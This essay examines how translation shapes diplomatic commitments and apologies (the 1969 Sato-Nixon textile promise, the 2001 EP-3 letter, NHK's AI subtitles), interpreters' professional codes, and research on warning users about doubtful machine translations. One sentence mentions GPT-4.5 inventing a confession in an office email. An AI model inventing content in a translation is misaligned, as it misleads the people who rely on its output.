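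A famous cautionary tale from diplomacy, about an American president who took a polite Japanese phrase literally, is mostly wrong. The records of what happened are more useful than the tale.

### What Sato told Nixon

In November 1969, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato went to Washington to secure the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to America. According to the legend, Sato answered *zensho shimasu*, roughly "I will deal with it appropriately", which can be as noncommittal as *kentō shimasu* ("we will consider it"). In this account, the interpreter said "I will do my best", Nixon took this as a promise, and he felt betrayed when no limits followed.

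In *New Perspective on a Legend of Prime Minister Sato's Remark*, Hinoki (2016) compared the declassified Japanese and American records and found that Sato didn't say *zensho shimasu*. Hinoki thinks other remarks by Sato may have affected how Nixon understood the promise.

Kakuei Tanaka settled the textile dispute as trade minister in 1971. In August 1972, when he was prime minister, he still believed the legend that Sato had used the phrase. This comes from Ishii (2009), *第2次日米繊維紛争（1969年‒1971年）* ("The Second Japan-US Textile Dispute"), a history based mainly on Nixon's presidential papers.

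Nixon and Sato discussed textiles with only their two interpreters present. The American interpreter, James Wickel, wrote the US record on 24 November, three days after the last meeting. The Japanese record carries the name of the foreign ministry's American bureau and the date 27 November, but Ishii reasons that only the Japanese interpreter, Genichi Akatani, could have written it. The best evidence of what the interpreters did is therefore their own records. There is no tape to check these against, because Nixon didn't install his recording system until 1971.

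Ishii compares the two records:

| | American record | Japanese record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Sato shakes hands on settling the textile problem | No mention of a handshake |
| 21 November, Sato on his character | Keeping promises is his creed | He isn't a man who speaks only for the moment, and sincerity is his creed |
| 21 November, Sato's commitment | He vows to work hard for the kind of agreement Nixon wants | There are many difficulties, but he asks Nixon to trust that he will do his best |

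In the American record, Sato also said "Please trust me", Nixon replied "Good enough", and they shook hands again.

In both versions Sato promises an effort without guaranteeing a result, but the English wording is stronger. "I vow to work for the agreement you want" commits a speaker's honour to a particular outcome, while "trust me to do my best" leaves room to fail. Either Wickel's English was stronger than Sato's Japanese, or the Japanese record is weaker than what Sato said.

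Ishii favours the second explanation. The Japanese wording is so close to *zensho shimasu* that he suspects the foreign ministry of editing it afterwards. He doubts the rumour of an interpreting mistake because Wickel interpreted at many important meetings between the two countries and must have been very good. This argument is reasonable for gross errors but less convincing for a single strong verb, since the experienced court interpreters whom Berk-Seligson observed made testimony firmer or softer without noticing.

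### A hedge lost between two Americans

There is a better reason to doubt the legend. Nixon was expecting a promise before the meeting began.

During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon told the textile industry, which was concentrated in the South, that he would negotiate limits on imports. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, discussed the subject secretly with Kei Wakaizumi, a professor whom Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, used as a private envoy. On the telephone they called themselves "Dr Jones" and "Mr Yoshida". At the end of September, Kissinger gave Wakaizumi two papers, one about nuclear weapons on Okinawa and one about textiles. The textile paper proposed five years of limits on all products made from wool and synthetic fibres. Imports of synthetics could grow by 5 per cent a year and imports of wool by 1 per cent.

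Sato was annoyed to receive the textile paper, because he had sent Wakaizumi to talk about Okinawa. On the morning of 15 November, shortly before Sato left for Washington, Wakaizumi told Kissinger that his "friend" agreed with the textile item and accepted the figures in principle, but wouldn't go into the numbers. That afternoon, Kissinger delighted Maurice Stans, the commerce secretary who had written the paper, by telling him that the Japanese had accepted it just as it was.

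The words "in principle" had disappeared in less than five hours, in a conversation between two Americans, where no translator could have restored them. Ishii says that the transcripts don't establish how far Sato had agreed to the details, so the hedge may well have mattered.

Nixon then received written terms in the *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The paper set out limits on all the products concerned and a deadline of about the end of the year for the two countries. It described Sato as holding himself "personally responsible" for achieving the agreement. In a covering memorandum, Kissinger told Nixon to handle the textile section with great care because it had been "pre-arranged with Prime Minister Sato".

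At the meeting on 20 November, however, Sato opposed "comprehensive" limits, meaning a cap on every type of product. Nixon asked for comprehensive limits again the next day. According to the Japanese record, Sato gave no direct answer and talked about his sincerity. A president who believed everything was already settled could easily have taken this as a ceremonial yes.

Ishii concludes that Sato promised to carry out the American demands and then couldn't. Ishii (2010) puts it more strongly in the second part of the history, *第2次日米繊維紛争（1969年–1971年）（2・完）*, writing that Sato clearly promised export limits by the end of the year. Hinoki's finding leaves more room for misunderstanding, but the two historians agree that the famous phrase doesn't explain the quarrel.

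### Two years of quarrelling

Sato kept the promise secret at home. The Japanese parliament had voted unanimously against export limits, and people were already joking that he had "bought rope with thread", because the last two syllables of "Okinawa" sound like the Japanese word for "rope". In January 1970, Kissinger rang "Mr Yoshida" to ask what had happened to his friend's promise for the end of December. They spoke by international telephone 89 times that year.

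In March, Sato told a diplomat in Washington to look for "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" to settle the matter with Kissinger, according to The Japan Times' *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (2011). In June he sent his new trade minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, to negotiate with Stans. Miyazawa offered one year of limits, only on products whose import might be harming American firms. He had asked Sato beforehand whether a secret agreement existed, and Sato had looked him in the eye and said no. Stans was holding Japan to terms that Miyazawa didn't know about, and the talks collapsed.

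Sato met Nixon again that October, apologised and renewed the promise. In March 1971, Japanese textile makers announced their own limits, which fell short of an agreement between governments. Nixon sent Sato a reproachful letter and said he would ask Congress for legislation (The Japan Times' *Nixon blamed Prime Minister Sato for textile talks breakdown in '71* (2014)).

In a *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, William Rogers warned that the dispute was weakening relations with Japan and making Sato's government less stable. Toyoda and Gabe (2020), in *The Precarious Linkage between Trade and Security*, found that American officials considered delaying the signature of the Okinawa treaty or holding back the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. Nixon and others rejected both ideas because they feared that a trade dispute would spread to security.

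In August 1971, Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes his private remark that October about the 1969 summit: "All we got was a promise. Never again." A week later, under threat of unilateral American action, Japan accepted a three-year agreement that gave the United States much of what it wanted.

### Would an explanation have helped?

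If the legend were true, the interpreter could have prevented the misunderstanding with one sentence explaining that *zensho shimasu* is often a polite way to promise nothing. Nixon could then have asked what Sato meant to do.

Given what actually happened, it is harder to see how an interpreter's explanation would have helped. A note that Sato's words might be a polite refusal could have misled Nixon, since Sato's own envoy had just accepted the terms in principle. A note that Sato had promised an effort but not a result would have been accurate, and Nixon might then have asked directly, "Do you accept comprehensive limits by the end of the year?" The same quarrel would have followed if Sato had said yes, and it would have started that morning, the day the two leaders announced the return of Okinawa, if he had said no. Sato had good reason to prefer a warm, vague answer, and no interpreter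 could have made him give a clear one.

If the two governments had compared their written records the following week, they would have found a vow in one and a best effort in the other while there was still time to agree on a single text. Modern transcription and translation would make this quick and cheap, but Sato, who hid the promise even from his own ministers, would hardly have wanted it.

The episode still shows why the wording of a commitment matters. "I vow to", "I will", "I will try to" and "I will do my best to" can all introduce the same details, but they express different degrees of commitment. A summary that records only "Sato agreed to textile limits" omits that difference, as Kissinger's report to Stans did.

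### "Very sorry" in English and Chinese

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, disappeared. The damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew.

China wanted an apology, but the United States believed its aircraft had done nothing wrong, and an apology might have implied that such flights should stop. According to a Hoover Institution chronology, Secretary of State Colin Powell first used the word "sorry" on 8 April, about the loss of a life, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said the same day that there would be no apology. Peter Moody, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, says Chinese officials rejected several draft letters for not going far enough. A senior US official told the Los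 Angeles Times that the stalemate ended when the Americans agreed to put "very" in front of "sorry" (*'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*).

The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, delivered the resulting letter on 11 April. The *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (2001) contains "very sorry" twice. The first time, Prueher asks the minister to tell the Chinese people and Wang Wei's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". Someone who had not caused the death might write the same thing to a bereaved family.

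The second "sorry" comes closer to an apology. The Americans are very sorry that "the entering of China's airspace and the landing did not have verbal clearance". "The entering" has no subject, so the sentence leaves out who entered the airspace. The regret covers the missing permission but not the collision or the surveillance. Just before it, Prueher writes that the crippled aircraft had followed international emergency procedures, which amounts to a defence. The Irish Times' *'Very sorry' letter from US ends spy plane stand-off with Chinese* judged that the second "sorry" carried a connotation of apology that the first did not.

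English uses "sorry" for both sympathy and apology. A Chinese translator has to choose among phrases that separate the two more clearly. Each government issued its own Chinese version of the 2001 letter.

| Wording | Who used it | Likely force |
|---|---|---|
| "Very sorry" | Prueher, in English | Sympathy or apology, depending on the sentence |
| *Feichang wanxi* | The US embassy, in some accounts | Great sympathy or regret, without admitting fault |
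| *Feichang baoqian* | The US embassy, according to the Los Angeles Times | "Very sorry", closer to an apology |
| *Shenbiao qianyi* | Chinese state media | A deep, formal apology |

Accounts of the embassy's wording conflict, perhaps because they describe different sentences of the letter, although some say the embassy used only *wanxi*. They agree that the Chinese media chose stronger wording. Mei Renyi, who directed the American Studies Center at Beijing Foreign Studies University, said at the time that nobody uses *shenbiao qianyi* in Chinese without admitting fault and accepting responsibility.

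China let the crew go, and each government could tell its own public a different story. Powell said, "There was nothing to apologize for", because an apology would have meant the Americans had done something wrong. The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that China's firm struggle had forced Washington to drop its "rude and unreasonable attitude" and say "very sorry" to the Chinese people. Both quotations appear in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 11 April, 2001* (2001).

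### An ambiguity both governments could use

If an AI system had translated the letter for both sides, it might have attached a note that the Chinese version was a formal apology but the English did not clearly admit fault. The note would have been correct, and it might have prolonged the crew's detention on Hainan. Chinese officials would have had to insist on a real apology or publicly accept that they hadn't received one. American officials would have had to disown the Chinese version or explain to Congress why they let it stand.

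Newspapers reported the difference between the translations almost at once. The Los Angeles Times described the rival versions, and a State Department spokesman said that the United States took responsibility only for the English letter. The arrangement survived, so complete secrecy was evidently unnecessary. Each government needed to be able to ignore the other's version, which is easy when a foreign newspaper points out the difference but much harder when the notice is part of the document both have accepted.

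A private note to the people drafting the letter would have been harmless and probably useful. Before agreeing to add "very", Prueher's staff would have wanted to know that Chinese officials could translate "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*. A note that helps the sender can sabotage the negotiation if the recipient also sees it.

A neutral translator who silently adapted the wording would also have caused trouble. *Feichang baoqian* is natural Chinese for "very sorry", but a system that used it for both sentences would have moved the letter somewhat toward the Chinese position, while *feichang wanxi* would have moved it toward the American one. Close translation is usually the safe choice, but it isn't fully possible here because English and Chinese words for regret don't correspond exactly. The embassy and the Chinese media solved the problem by producing separate translations, with each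 side responsible only for its own.

The letter's ambiguity led Chinese readers who trusted their newspapers to believe that the United States had accepted blame. It also left the underlying dispute open, and Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister, told Prueher that the case wasn't over. Such ambiguity would be unacceptable in a court or a hospital, where one person has to act on a single meaning. In 2001, however, the two governments understood the difference between the readings well enough, and their immediate concern was whether the crew would go home. Prueher later said that much of negotiating with China is building ladders for it to climb down from untenable positions.

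Such arrangements may be harder to keep up now. In 2001, most Chinese readers depended on the version in their newspapers. Today a reader who obtains the English text can ask a chatbot whether the Americans apologised, and it may give a confident yes or no to a question the drafters deliberately left open.

The United Nations may have used a difference between languages in a similar way. Sodekawa's *Possible Truths Inside Mistranslations* considers whether a discrepancy in Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, was an intentional mistranslation to win both sides' agreement. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which needn't mean all of them. The French text says *des territoires occupés*, which readers can take as "from *the* occupied territories". An AI system told to make the two texts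 consistent would have to take a position on a long-running border dispute. Russian, another official UN language, has no articles, so a Russian translator can leave the question open without any special wording.

Sodekawa also describes a case in which a vague translation did not help, unlike in the 2001 letter. When Japan and China restored diplomatic relations in 1972, Tanaka, who also believed the *zensho shimasu* legend, offered China an apology for the past, but the translation made it sound banal. Nobody on the Japanese side appears to have wanted that ambiguity. A vague translation helps when both parties can accept either reading, and the Chinese hosts had reason to resent a trivial apology for a devastating war.

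### The name of some islands

A single noun can also commit its user to a position. Japan controls a group of small islands in the East China Sea and calls them the Senkaku Islands, while China claims them and calls them Diaoyu.

On 10 February 2025, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. NHK's website used Google's AI translation to produce subtitles in several languages from English ones. Some of the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands "Diaoyu", the Chinese name for them. Two days later, NHK announced that it was ending the multilingual service for this reason, as Jiji Press reported in *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

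The subtitle identified the right islands, so it would pass a simple test of literal accuracy. The name would also have seemed normal to a viewer in Beijing, just as a Spanish speaker expects to see *Islas Malvinas* for the Falkland Islands. But by adapting the name to its audience, the software made Japan's public broadcaster use the name preferred by the Chinese government, which disputes Japan's ownership.

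In 2024, an NHK radio broadcast included a statement that the islands belonged to China. Four senior executives gave back part of their salaries and another resigned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan NHK Executive Team Returns Salaries After Broadcast Error*. That earlier scandal may help explain why NHK closed the whole service over one name, but that is a guess.

Names are much easier to control than tone. NHK could have supplied a list of fixed translations, including the Chinese characters for "Senkaku", and had software check every subtitle against it. But if a Chinese spokeswoman says "Diaoyu" in a clip about China's reaction, a blanket replacement would make her use Japan's name for islands she is claiming for China. The system therefore needs to identify who is speaking and apply NHK's term only to the broadcaster's own words, keeping "Diaoyu" in the spokeswoman's.

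### Documents, talks and AI

Public comments on AI in diplomacy tend to treat documents as the safer task. In November 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General said that AI could help diplomats process information and translate documents but couldn't fully replace human contact in negotiations, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов*, 2026). A month earlier, Grigory Karasin, a senator and former Russian ambassador to Britain, said that AI wouldn't be able to replace interpreters at diplomatic talks (RT's *Сенатор Карасин*, 2026). Both statements are opinions, without error rates or details of how any ministry uses the technology.

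A ministry would do better to sort its translation work by what depends on the exact words than by whether they are written or spoken. Most diplomatic documents are routine, and software can produce a first-draft translation of a fisheries report with little danger. But the most delicate wording of the 2001 crisis was in a letter of a few short paragraphs. Any statement, written or spoken, that apologises, threatens, recognises a claim or makes a commitment needs a human translator who knows how the negotiators arrived at the wording.

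Before using a model on such a text, a ministry would need to know whether the model can preserve an ambiguity. The four-language benchmark doesn't measure this, since its checklists give credit for conveying the intention the judge inferred. Prueher's letter would make a poor test, because models' training data probably includes many articles about it. Researchers could write new letters containing sentences with two intended meanings, have a model translate them, and ask readers of each language which meanings they consider possible. A good translation would leave both meanings open. The test should also include some sentences that are ambiguous by accident, which a good system should ask the drafter to clarify.

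### Bargaining across languages

The textile talks were also a negotiation about numbers. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) examines how language affects bargaining between AI agents, comparing negotiations in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In a game about exchanging resources, the volume of trade in English differed significantly from the volume in each of the three Indian languages (p = 0.000001), which didn't differ significantly from one another. Language didn't significantly affect either player's payoff or the number of rounds.

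So the language changed how much the agents traded but had no detectable effect on which agent did better. The payoff result may be less reassuring than it looks, because the published statistics for the two players are identical, as one would expect if one player's gain was always the other's loss. In such a game, language could not make both players better off or both worse off, as a misunderstanding in a real negotiation can.

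*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) separates more of the possible causes. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played buyer and seller for up to 16 turns in 12 second-hand sales from an existing collection, each with a listing price and private targets for both sides. The researchers varied the language (English or Korean), the seller's need for cash (none or strong) and the buyer's character (cooperative, neutral or headstrong). They ran each of the 12 combinations three times on every sale, which produced 432 negotiations, 430 of them usable.

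The character instructions were in the same language as the conversation, so if headstrong buyers behave differently in Korean than in English, the cause could be how the model bargains in Korean or how it understands the Korean for "concede slowly". The sales also kept their American locations and dollar prices, so the Korean conversations were still set in an American market.

The buyer and seller in that experiment always speak the same language, so it can't show how translation affects a negotiation, but the design would be easy to extend. The buyer could write in Korean and the seller in English, with a translation model passing messages between them. One version of the model would stay close to the wording, another would adapt the tone, and a third would add notes about possible polite refusals. A fourth group, in which both sides share a language, would show how much of any effect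 came from translation.

Because the agents have private targets, researchers would know whether a seller who said "that would be difficult" was at their limit or had room to move. They could count how often each kind of translation led the buyer to give up too early or push too hard. After every deal, they should also ask both sides to write down separately what they had agreed, including anything they had promised to try to do. If both sides record the same price but one records a vow and the other a best effort, the average sale price won't show that disagreement. Some of the bargainers would have to be people, since an AI agent doesn't have to answer to ministers or voters.

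## What interpreters' codes allow them to change or explain

Human interpreters also choose between keeping the wording, adapting it and explaining it, but their professional codes limit that choice in ways that depend on where they work. If a patient answers a surgeon's proposal with "I'll think about it", a hospital interpreter may point out that the patient and surgeon could be misunderstanding each other. A court interpreter normally translates the same answer from a witness without adding an explanation.

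### In court

Under U.S. Courts' *Standards for Performance and Professional Responsibility for Contract Court Interpreters*, interpreters in federal courts must preserve the speaker's level of language and work "without explanation", and may not change, omit or add anything. State courts have a similar rule in the National Center for State Courts' *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*. NAJIT's *A history of the code of ethics for judiciary interpreters* dates the model code to 1995. Under the code's commentary, accuracy includes style and register, and interpreters should translate even obscene, rambling or apparently mistaken statements.

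These rules don't require word-for-word translation, and the model code's commentary rejects literal versions that distort the meaning. *Contract Court Interpreters in The Federal Court*, a guidance card from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, tells interpreters to avoid unnatural phrasing unless the speaker's own words were unnatural, and to approximate the meaning of idioms. So an interpreter may replace a Spanish idiom with an English one, but may not soften a witness's rude language.

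Indiana courts forbid interpreters to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" any statement. Interpreters there can't simplify a judge's question either, even if the defendant seems unable to follow it. The defendant has to ask for a simpler version through the interpreter. Indiana also expects interpreters to convey the speaker's emotions with their voices, whereas the model code asks them to convey emotional emphasis without mimicking the speaker. Hale's ideal interpreter, who performs like an actor, fits Indiana's rule better than the model code's.

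The model code's commentary allows an exception to "without explanation". If a phrase has no direct equivalent, or only the interpreter can clear up a misunderstanding, the interpreter should ask the court's permission to explain. In federal court, an interpreter who needs clarification raises a hand and says, "Your Honor, the interpreter requests..." The third person shows that the request doesn't come from the witness, and the judge can refuse it.

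Courts have good reasons to be this strict. The interpreter's English becomes the official record, and a U.S. Courts manual cites Berk-Seligson's finding that an interpreter's politeness and hedging influence jurors. The manual also tells interpreters not to convert kilos into pounds or correct a speaker's mistakes. Lawyers can't easily question an interpreter the way they can question a witness about an odd answer. An interpreter who volunteered that "people from her region say yes to be polite" would be giving evidence neither side had called for.

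### In hospitals

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) publishes the main American standards for medical interpreters. The basic requirements in its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) are much the same as those in the court rules. Interpreters should repeat everything, even if it seems redundant or rude, and replicate the speaker's register, style and tone. They shouldn't replace a doctor's technical terms with simpler ones unless the patient's language has no equivalent, but they may ask the doctor to rephrase.

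The standards go further than the court rules by requiring interpreters to alert everyone to any significant cultural misunderstanding. For example, if a doctor asks a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to swallow a pill, the interpreter may point out the conflict. The interpreter doesn't need a judge's permission, and the doctor and patient still decide what to do about the pill.

NCIHC's revised code, the *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, was still a draft in July 2026. Its *Publications and Webinar Catalog* still listed the 2005 standards in April 2026. The *Introduction to the Revised Code* compares interpreting to nursing and teaching, where practitioners use judgement to get the best outcome in each situation rather than follow rigid rules.

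The new flexibility doesn't extend to the speaker's manner. In NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, which accompanies the draft, interpreters keep the speaker's level of politeness, convey uncertainty and irony, and respect pauses and hesitations. In one scenario, a surgeon is very rude to a patient. The interpreter conveys the rudeness, then asks whether the patient is distressed and would like the interpreter to request more courtesy. If the interpreter had softened the surgeon's words, the patient would have been spared some distress but would have missed a reason to look for another surgeon.

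The draft lets interpreters explain more. For instance, they may mention that some patients avoid saying "no" directly, so a doctor could wrongly assume consent. But they should treat what they know about a culture as a hypothesis about the individual and check it before acting on it. Instead of saying "people who speak this language believe...", they should say that many such people have probably heard of the belief.

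One drawback of judging by outcomes is that two conscientious interpreters could handle the same appointment differently. This approach could also tempt an interpreter to nudge a reluctant patient toward a treatment that seems sensible. To guard against this, the draft instructs interpreters not to manipulate the message to influence anyone's choice.

### At conferences

The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) represents interpreters who work at summits and other multilingual meetings. The 2018 version of its *Code of professional ethics* (2014) deals mainly with secrecy and working conditions. It requires members to work "with all due professionalism" but has no clause on tone, clarification or cultural explanation.

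The *Interpretation Guide* (2017), a practical handbook based on AIIC's standards, tells conference interpreters to convey the speaker's emphasis, tone and nuance as well as the substance. It also tells them to make the speech their own and to be convincing. A dull speaker might therefore sound livelier in the interpretation than in the original, which a court interpreter could not allow. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2025) also says that conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, often make "necessary adjustments to the speech".

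| | US courts | US health care (NCIHC) | Conferences (AIIC code, 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must interpreters keep tone and register? | Yes | Yes | No clause, but practical advice says to convey tone |
| May they interrupt to clarify? | Yes, with the judge's permission | Yes | No clause |
| May they explain a cultural point? | Rarely. The state model code allows it with permission, if only the interpreter can clear up the misunderstanding | Yes, if the misunderstanding is significant | No clause |
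| How do they announce it? | "Your Honor, the interpreter requests..." | They tell everyone that they are speaking as the interpreter | No clause |

### Asylum interviews

An asylum interview resembles both a medical appointment and a court hearing. Interpreting at one is a form of community interpreting, which helps people deal with public services in a language they don't speak. Garcia Beyaert (2015), in *Ethics and Standards*, proposes "communicative autonomy" as a basic principle for this work, meaning that each person stays in control of their own communication. Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, compares several codes and distinguishes community interpreters, who should let the parties explore cultural differences themselves, from intercultural mediators, whose job includes explaining those differences.

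But the official conducting the interview is also collecting evidence. Suppose an applicant calls her uncle "my father", as is common where she grew up. If the interpreter says nothing, the official may later find two fathers in her account and doubt all of it. If the interpreter explains the custom unprompted and gets it wrong, the official may rely on the interpreter's mistake. The safest course is to translate "my father", tell both people that the word may have more than one meaning, and let the official ask her whom she means, so that her own answer goes into the record.

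### The conduit model and its critics

The strict rules rest on the conduit model, in which the interpreter is a neutral channel that carries messages without affecting them. Pennsylvania Courts (2026) still say the interpreter's principal role is to be a conduit. *The Role of Language Technology in Doctor-patient Communication* (Codrean, 2026) traces the model to the engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948, writing about telegraphs and telephones, described communication as a message passing from a source through a transmitter, a channel and a receiver to its destination. Comparing interpreters to such a channel seemed reasonable because early researchers on interpreting studied conferences, where a speaker addresses an audience that often doesn't answer.

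It works less well when people talk to each other. In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), the Swedish linguist Cecilia Wadensjö analysed recordings of real Swedish-Russian conversations in settings such as clinics and police stations. She found that interpreters also coordinate the conversation by influencing who speaks next, asking for repetition and sorting out confusion. Even an interpreter who adds nothing does some of this, because each translated sentence gives the other person a turn to speak.

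Conference interpreters don't fit the conduit model perfectly either. Zwischenberger (2015), in *Simultaneous Conference Interpreting and a Supernorm That Governs It All*, calls the model a "supernorm" and argues that AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, promotes it while making contradictory demands. AIIC expects complete loyalty to the original, yet wants a clear and lively speech even if the original was neither. People also disagree about what loyalty requires. Zwischenberger cites a small study by Daniel Gile in which professional interpreters and other listeners varied considerably in how faithful they judged an interpretation to be.

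These findings describe what interpreters do, which doesn't settle what they should do. A court could accept that every interpreter has some small, unavoidable influence on the conversation and still forbid explanations because they would add a larger influence that can be avoided. But the research does rule out the assumption that an interpreter who offers no explanations has had no effect. According to Codrean, Hale concluded that interpreters combine the two roles in practice, sometimes keeping strictly to the message and sometimes adapting to the audience.

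A human interpreter who invented a confession, as GPT-4.5 did in the office email, would have broken both the court and the hospital rules. Translation software still looks more like a conduit than any person does, because it has no face and no obvious opinions.

### An intervention, step by step

In this invented example, a surgeon proposes an operation next Tuesday. The Japanese patient replies *kangaete okimasu*, "I'll think about it". An interpreter who follows NCIHC's guidance might proceed like this:

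1. The interpreter translates the reply as it stands. The surgeon says, "Good, I'll put you down for Tuesday," and the interpreter translates that too.
2. The patient looks at the floor. The surgeon seems to have heard a yes, but the interpreter waits a moment in case either of them raises the matter.
3. Neither does, so the interpreter says in English and then in Japanese, "This is the interpreter speaking. I'd like to check that we have all understood each other."
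4. The interpreter tells the surgeon, "I'm not sure whether the patient has agreed to Tuesday. Could you ask?" and repeats this in Japanese.
5. The surgeon asks, "What would you like to do about Tuesday?" The interpreter goes back to translating in the first person. The patient says, "I'd like to talk to my daughter before I decide."

The interpreter never tells the surgeon what the patient meant, because the interpreter doesn't know. At step 4, the interpreter could instead have explained that some patients avoid a direct "no". The surgeon would have learned something useful for next time, but the explanation would also have suggested, in front of the patient, that he was trying to refuse. The open question works as well for a patient who means no as for one who hasn't decided or one who is happy to go ahead.

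Saying everything in both languages also matters. If the interpreter spoke privately with the patient in Japanese and then announced, "He wants to wait," the surgeon wouldn't know whether the interpreter had suggested waiting. Under the federal courts' guidance card, interpreters in interviews tell the English speakers that they are about to ask the other person for clarification, then repeat the answer in English.

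### What software can copy

Software has an advantage at step 3 because it can show notes on screen, separate from the translation, without anyone having to stop talking. A human interpreter uses the same voice to translate and to explain, and so has to announce each change of role. An app that speaks its translations aloud would also need an announcement, or a second voice.

An interpreter's intervention stops the whole consultation, so interpreters have a reason to save it for misunderstandings that matter. An app that can add notes easily lacks this useful restraint. It could attach a warning to every "maybe", and people might stop reading the warnings.

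Interpreters also get information that software usually lacks. AIIC requires its members to insist on seeing documents in advance and to request a briefing where appropriate. NCIHC's draft suggests asking the clinician beforehand about the patient's situation and the purpose of the appointment. A hospital could give the software the same information in a translation brief, if its privacy rules allow.

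A system that works only from text can't see a patient looking at the floor. AIIC's code requires members to have a direct view of the speaker and the room, apart from exceptional cases. In an older joint statement on interpreting technology, AIIC and other associations complained that interpreters who work from screens miss people's reactions and can't tell how listeners have received the message.

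The transcript still contains a clue, however. A language model could detect the mismatch when "I'll think about it" is followed by "I'll put you down for Tuesday", even without a camera. A system that added a note only after such a mismatch would be following step 2, and would interrupt much less often than one that flagged every indirect phrase. But it would miss the patient who says a polite "yes" and frowns.

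Accountability is harder to reproduce in AI translation. Federal court interpreters take an oath, become officers of the court and must correct any error they discover. AIIC's disciplinary committee can penalise members who break its code. A translation model can't take an oath, and an app may have no way to tell a patient later that a translation was wrong. A hospital or court that uses AI translation should therefore name a person who receives reports of errors and has a duty to correct them.

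### Professional advice on AI

NCIHC's draft mentions AI in two examples. Interpreters should use only note-taking tools, including AI tools, that comply with the US health privacy law HIPAA, and they should learn about the AI that doctors use, such as software that writes up consultations. This is sensible advice for a person who works alongside AI, but it doesn't help a hospital decide when an AI interpreter should speak up.

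The University of Leeds' *AIIC conference interpreter and interpreter trainer Barbara Beth Usser Conte* reports a talk by an AIIC member, which does not represent the association's policy. According to this account, AI can help interpreters prepare by making glossaries and summaries, but humans have the advantage in emotional intelligence, awareness of the situation, professional ethics and adapting to clients.

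Interpreters have a stake in these arguments because AI could take their work. In its older joint statement, AIIC objects in a single sentence to both lower quality and worse working conditions for interpreters. Companies that sell AI interpreting have the opposite interest, so neither side's assurances can replace tests. Some of the claimed human advantages already look doubtful. According to the Leeds account, humans can distinguish primary from secondary information and AI cannot, but language models now routinely summarise long documents. Court interpreters may not leave out secondary information anyway. The federal manual bans summaries because they replace the speaker's full statement with the interpreter's judgement of what is important.

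## Experiments on warning people about doubtful translations

A warning beside a translation helps only if people catch more of the bad translations without rejecting good ones. Most experiments on such warnings have used factual errors, such as a garbled medical instruction. The closest thing to a test of tone comes from Korean family chats and involves only one language.

People seem to need help spotting doubtful translations. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied 452 people in a public museum and found that those who didn't know both languages often relied too much on translations. They had no way to judge the quality and no alternative to use. People can't count on noticing a problem later, either. For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), two annotators marked 222 misunderstandings in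 14 meetings between pairs of people who spoke different languages, and attributed 36.5 per cent of them to translation errors. Participants acknowledged only 57 per cent of all the misunderstandings.

### Doctors and discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 65 doctors 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate. None of the doctors knew Chinese. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence.

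The doctors first did this unaided, then repeated it with one of two aids. Thirty saw ratings from a quality-estimation model, a program that scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. It rated the Chinese as matching the original, keeping most of its meaning, or missing significant parts. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which is the Chinese put back into English by the same translation software.

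The main measure rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Doctors who saw the verdicts improved from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who saw back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6, not a significant change.

For dangerous errors, however, doctors did better with the back-translation than with the quality model's verdict. One faulty translation told the patient to start taking two antibiotics. Of the doctors who saw the back-translation, 94 per cent correctly held it back, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw the verdict. For a faulty version of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91 and 37 per cent. The quality model had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as matching the original.

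Back-translation did badly overall because doctors who saw it were less likely to accept good translations. Translating the Chinese back into English can add errors, so a good Chinese sentence can become strange English. Back-translation caught more of the dangerous errors than the quality model did, but the doctors had less confidence in it, rating it 1.6 out of 5 for clinical use, against 2.6 for the quality model.

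The experiment used 2023 software and tested errors of meaning, not tone. Mehandru and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues in which people tried to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident in their messages but didn't improve the translations.

### Four kinds of feedback

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers in the United States, who knew little Spanish, to imagine passing on COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. According to bilingual annotators, half were safe to share and half needed checking. Participants decided on each one alone, then again with one of four kinds of feedback:

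- **Highlights:** coloured marks on doubtful Spanish words
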